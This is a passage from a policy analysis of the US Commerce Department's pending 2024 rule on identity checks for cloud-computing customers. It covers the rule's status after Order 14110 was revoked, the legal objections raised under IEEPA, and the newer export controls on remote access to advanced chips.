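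ITIF was more concerned about trust. Foreign customers already worried that the American government could reach their systems and data, and a broad power over their accounts would add to that worry while the United States was negotiating a new data-transfer agreement with the European Union. The concern is plausible even if Commerce never used the power, because a company choosing where to keep its records for ten years has to consider what a future Secretary might do. ITIF noted that the Secretary could apparently delay special measures indefinitely by citing harm to legitimate business or foreign policy. It preferred that President Biden rescind the order and that government and industry work together to detect abuse and stop unscrupulous resellers.

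Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the 2024 proposal, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024). The main trade groups focused on the identity checks and the AI training reports. The Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include cloud providers, described the special measures in its letter but did not argue for or against them.

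Like the experts who briefed NSTAC, SIIA (2024) expected identity checks to push malicious customers to foreign providers, which it said may be less experienced at detecting attacks. This objection applies to special measures too. A ban would push customers abroad more forcefully than an identity check, since even those willing to prove who they were could not stay. Attackers would still lose servers that make their traffic look American, so a ban could be worthwhile against a reseller that serves many of them. A ban on a whole country is harder to justify because most of the customers it drove away would be legitimate.

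The US Chamber of Commerce (Voci) wanted identity checks only for customers from countries of concern, or at least an exemption for those from allies and major trading partners. It also asked the Commerce Department to consider whether a country had a legal assistance agreement with the United States. This gentler use of a country list would have required an honest customer in a listed country to prove its identity but allowed it to keep its server.

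## What became of the proposed rule

Commerce's proposal seems dormant but still pending. The last recorded step was the close of the comment period on 29 April 2024. As of December 2026, there is no sign that Commerce has issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, though the evidence against a withdrawal is indirect.

### The record since April 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal under the regulatory identifier 0694-AJ35, with comments going to docket DOC-2021-0007. Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, and once a year the Department of Commerce also publishes a statement of the ones it considers most important. The cloud rule was already missing from the fall 2024 *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, when Biden was still in office. The Bureau's four entries in that statement covered connected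 vehicles, peptide synthesisers, military and intelligence users, and crime controls. Its three priorities in the statement for fiscal year 2026 are export controls on AI, copper tariffs and drones.

The rule's omission from these lists shows that it was not a priority, but doesn't prove that Commerce withdrew it. The lists leave out most of the department's work, which includes several hundred planned actions on fisheries alone. The rule's own entry in the online agenda would be better evidence. According to the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which covers November 2025 to October 2026, the department groups its rules by stage, from early planning to completion. Agencies normally record a withdrawal as a completed action.

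Two policy trackers also treat the proposal as unfinished. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation" and records nothing after April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. A tracker could miss a quiet withdrawal, but it would probably not miss a final rule covering the whole American cloud industry.

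Commerce could also have revived the proposal under another identifier. It planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control, under identifier 0694-AJ90, but did so in November 2026 under 0694-AK50. That later rule covers remote use of computing power, but it amends the export regulations and does not create the customer identification programs proposed in 2024.

The proposal imposes no obligations on providers whether it is pending or withdrawn, but its status affects how Commerce could issue a final rule. Commerce would have to propose the rule again after a withdrawal, but it can finalize a pending proposal directly if the final rule is what courts call a "logical outgrowth" of the version the public saw. Even if the proposal is still pending, Commerce would be wise to seek new comments, because one of the two executive orders behind it is no longer in effect.

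### The loss of Order 14110

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. The revocation removed the stated basis for two sections of the proposed rule, § 7.308 on AI training reports and § 7.303 on foreign resellers, but did not cancel the rule itself. IEEPA gives its powers to the President, so Commerce can use them only if the President delegates them.

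Order 13984 has no reporting duty for AI training, so Commerce would probably have to drop § 7.308 unless a President issued a new order. The reseller duty is less clear-cut. Under Order 13984 alone, an American provider would still have to verify a foreign reseller's identity, because the reseller is a foreign customer. But the provider would no longer have to make the reseller verify its own customers, which would reopen the gap that Commerce had tried to close.

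In that case, the special measures would become more important because they would be the rule's main tool against careless resellers. They would work more slowly than the checks § 7.303 would have required from the start, because Commerce would have to establish a pattern of abuse before it could act against a particular reseller.

The ADP exemption would become more valuable without the AI training reports and the reseller duty, which were the main burdens it left in place. A provider with an approved ADP would then be free of almost everything except special measures.

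Order 13984 is still in force. It relies on IEEPA powers, which require a declared emergency, and Trump has renewed that emergency twice. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), dated 27 March, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken to address the emergency and notes that Order 14110 has been revoked. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, does the same and extends the emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026.

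Neither notice requires Commerce to finish the rule. Order 13984 bars the department from using special measures until 180 days after it issues final identity-check regulations. An exemption would have no effect now because providers are not yet required to have a customer identification program.

### Legal objections to a final rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was a sufficient basis for the rule. The act covers transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but under a customer identification program (CIP), providers would have to check every customer to find out who is foreign.

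Commerce can reasonably answer that, under § 7.302, the rule stops applying to an account once the provider has determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. IEEPA also lets the government require records and reports about the transactions it covers, and a provider can't keep records on its foreign customers without first identifying them. This argument is strongest if the initial check is light. If providers had to demand a passport or driving licence from every American customer, a court might well conclude that Commerce was regulating domestic business.

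The treatment of beneficial owners is harder to defend. The proposed rule would have covered an American company if one foreign individual exercised "substantial control" over it, even if that person owned no shares. Courts have read "interest" broadly in sanctions cases, but it is hard to argue that a foreign manager who owns no part of a company has an interest in its server contract. Commerce could reduce the legal risk by counting only people who own part of the company.

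Special measures largely avoid the problem, since they apply only to foreign persons. So does the ADP, because it is voluntary.

Special measures are more exposed to another limit in IEEPA, which does not let the President restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as films, photographs and news. Much of what customers keep on rented servers fits that description.

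In 2020 Commerce tried to ban several kinds of transaction with the video app TikTok, including American companies' hosting of its data. A federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the bans that October in *Marland v. Trump*, finding that they probably violated the exclusion for informational materials. A judge in Washington reached a similar conclusion in December. Both rulings were preliminary, and they may not extend to cloud servers, because TikTok exists mainly to carry videos and cloud servers do many other things.

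An identity check would probably survive this objection, because a verified customer could publish whatever it liked. A ban on all accounts from one country is much more vulnerable, because it would take down that country's newspapers and film archives along with the attackers' servers. The government would have to argue that this was incidental to stopping cyberattacks. Commerce would have a stronger case if it acted against named attackers or resellers, or imposed conditions that left lawful publishers online.

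The requirement to report AI training was open to a procedural objection. The definition reproduced by AGORA left the technical conditions for a reportable model to "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without notice and comment. An interpretive rule is supposed to explain an existing duty, but a computing threshold would decide who had the duty. A similar issue arose in *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996). The Agriculture Department had required secure enclosures for dangerous animals and then announced, without public comment, that the fence must be eight feet high. A federal appeals court held that such a number needed notice and comment.

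Commerce might have invoked the exception for military and foreign affairs functions, or argued that AI changes too quickly for a full rulemaking each time. Proposing the threshold for comment would have been the simplest solution. The question now matters only if a President restores the reporting duty.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also complained that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover almost any online service into which users enter information. That is an exaggeration, because the definition requires that customers be able to run software that is "not predefined", which someone filling in a web form can't do. But Commerce gave the complaint some basis by including domain name resolution, which does not normally run customers' software. Removing such services would make the rule easier to defend.

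The Coalition's last general objection was that the record contained no substantial support for the claim that the rule was likely to work. Courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not adequately explained. Commerce would need a convincing response to NSTAC's finding that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse, though it would not need a precise estimate of how many attacks the rule would prevent. Its best response is probably that the records would help investigators, but it would then have to explain why exempt providers need not keep them.

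### Newer controls on remote computing

Since 2025 Commerce has addressed foreign use of American computing power mainly through export controls on chips. This is a change in both its priorities and its legal position. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in a restricted country could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not have imported without a licence. This history weakens ITIF's 2021 argument that export controls already made special measures unnecessary, because Commerce would first have had to change its own interpretation of the regulations.

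The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy* (January 2026) changed how Commerce assesses applications to export advanced chips. An export licence applies to a shipment of chips, so it can affect cloud customers only through conditions on the company that receives the chips. It does not let Commerce reward American providers for deterring abuse or close a foreign country's cloud accounts.

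The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in the same month. The bill would add remote access to the export control statute, giving Commerce clear authority to require licences for it. As passed by the House, it had no equivalent of the ADP exemption. Commerce could use licensing under the bill to restrict particular foreign users, as special measures would.

Commerce went further in November 2026 without waiting for a new statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency takes comments. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies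 to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping the chips themselves.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres that share work as a single system. The control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips. Centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence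 or "face future export restrictions".

To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. This resembles the search for beneficial owners in a CIP, but the new checks are meant to establish where a large customer or its parent company is based, not to help investigators trace an attack.

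The November rule's exceptions depend on what the chips do or who owns the company. Unlike with the ADP exemption, a provider can't earn one by being good at detecting malicious customers. One exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Another applies to a new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It excuses companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter files certain reports.

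Special measures have a closer parallel. The Secretary of Commerce can add to the list of five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under the export regulations. It may put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List. As with § 7.307, Commerce could act against either a place or a person, but it would restrict trade rather than cloud accounts.

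The new rule would do little about the attackers who prompted Order 13984. They rent small servers that fall far below the threshold, and many of those servers are in the United States. The November rule applies to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so federal rules still don't require a provider to verify the identity of a foreign customer who rents an ordinary server in Virginia.
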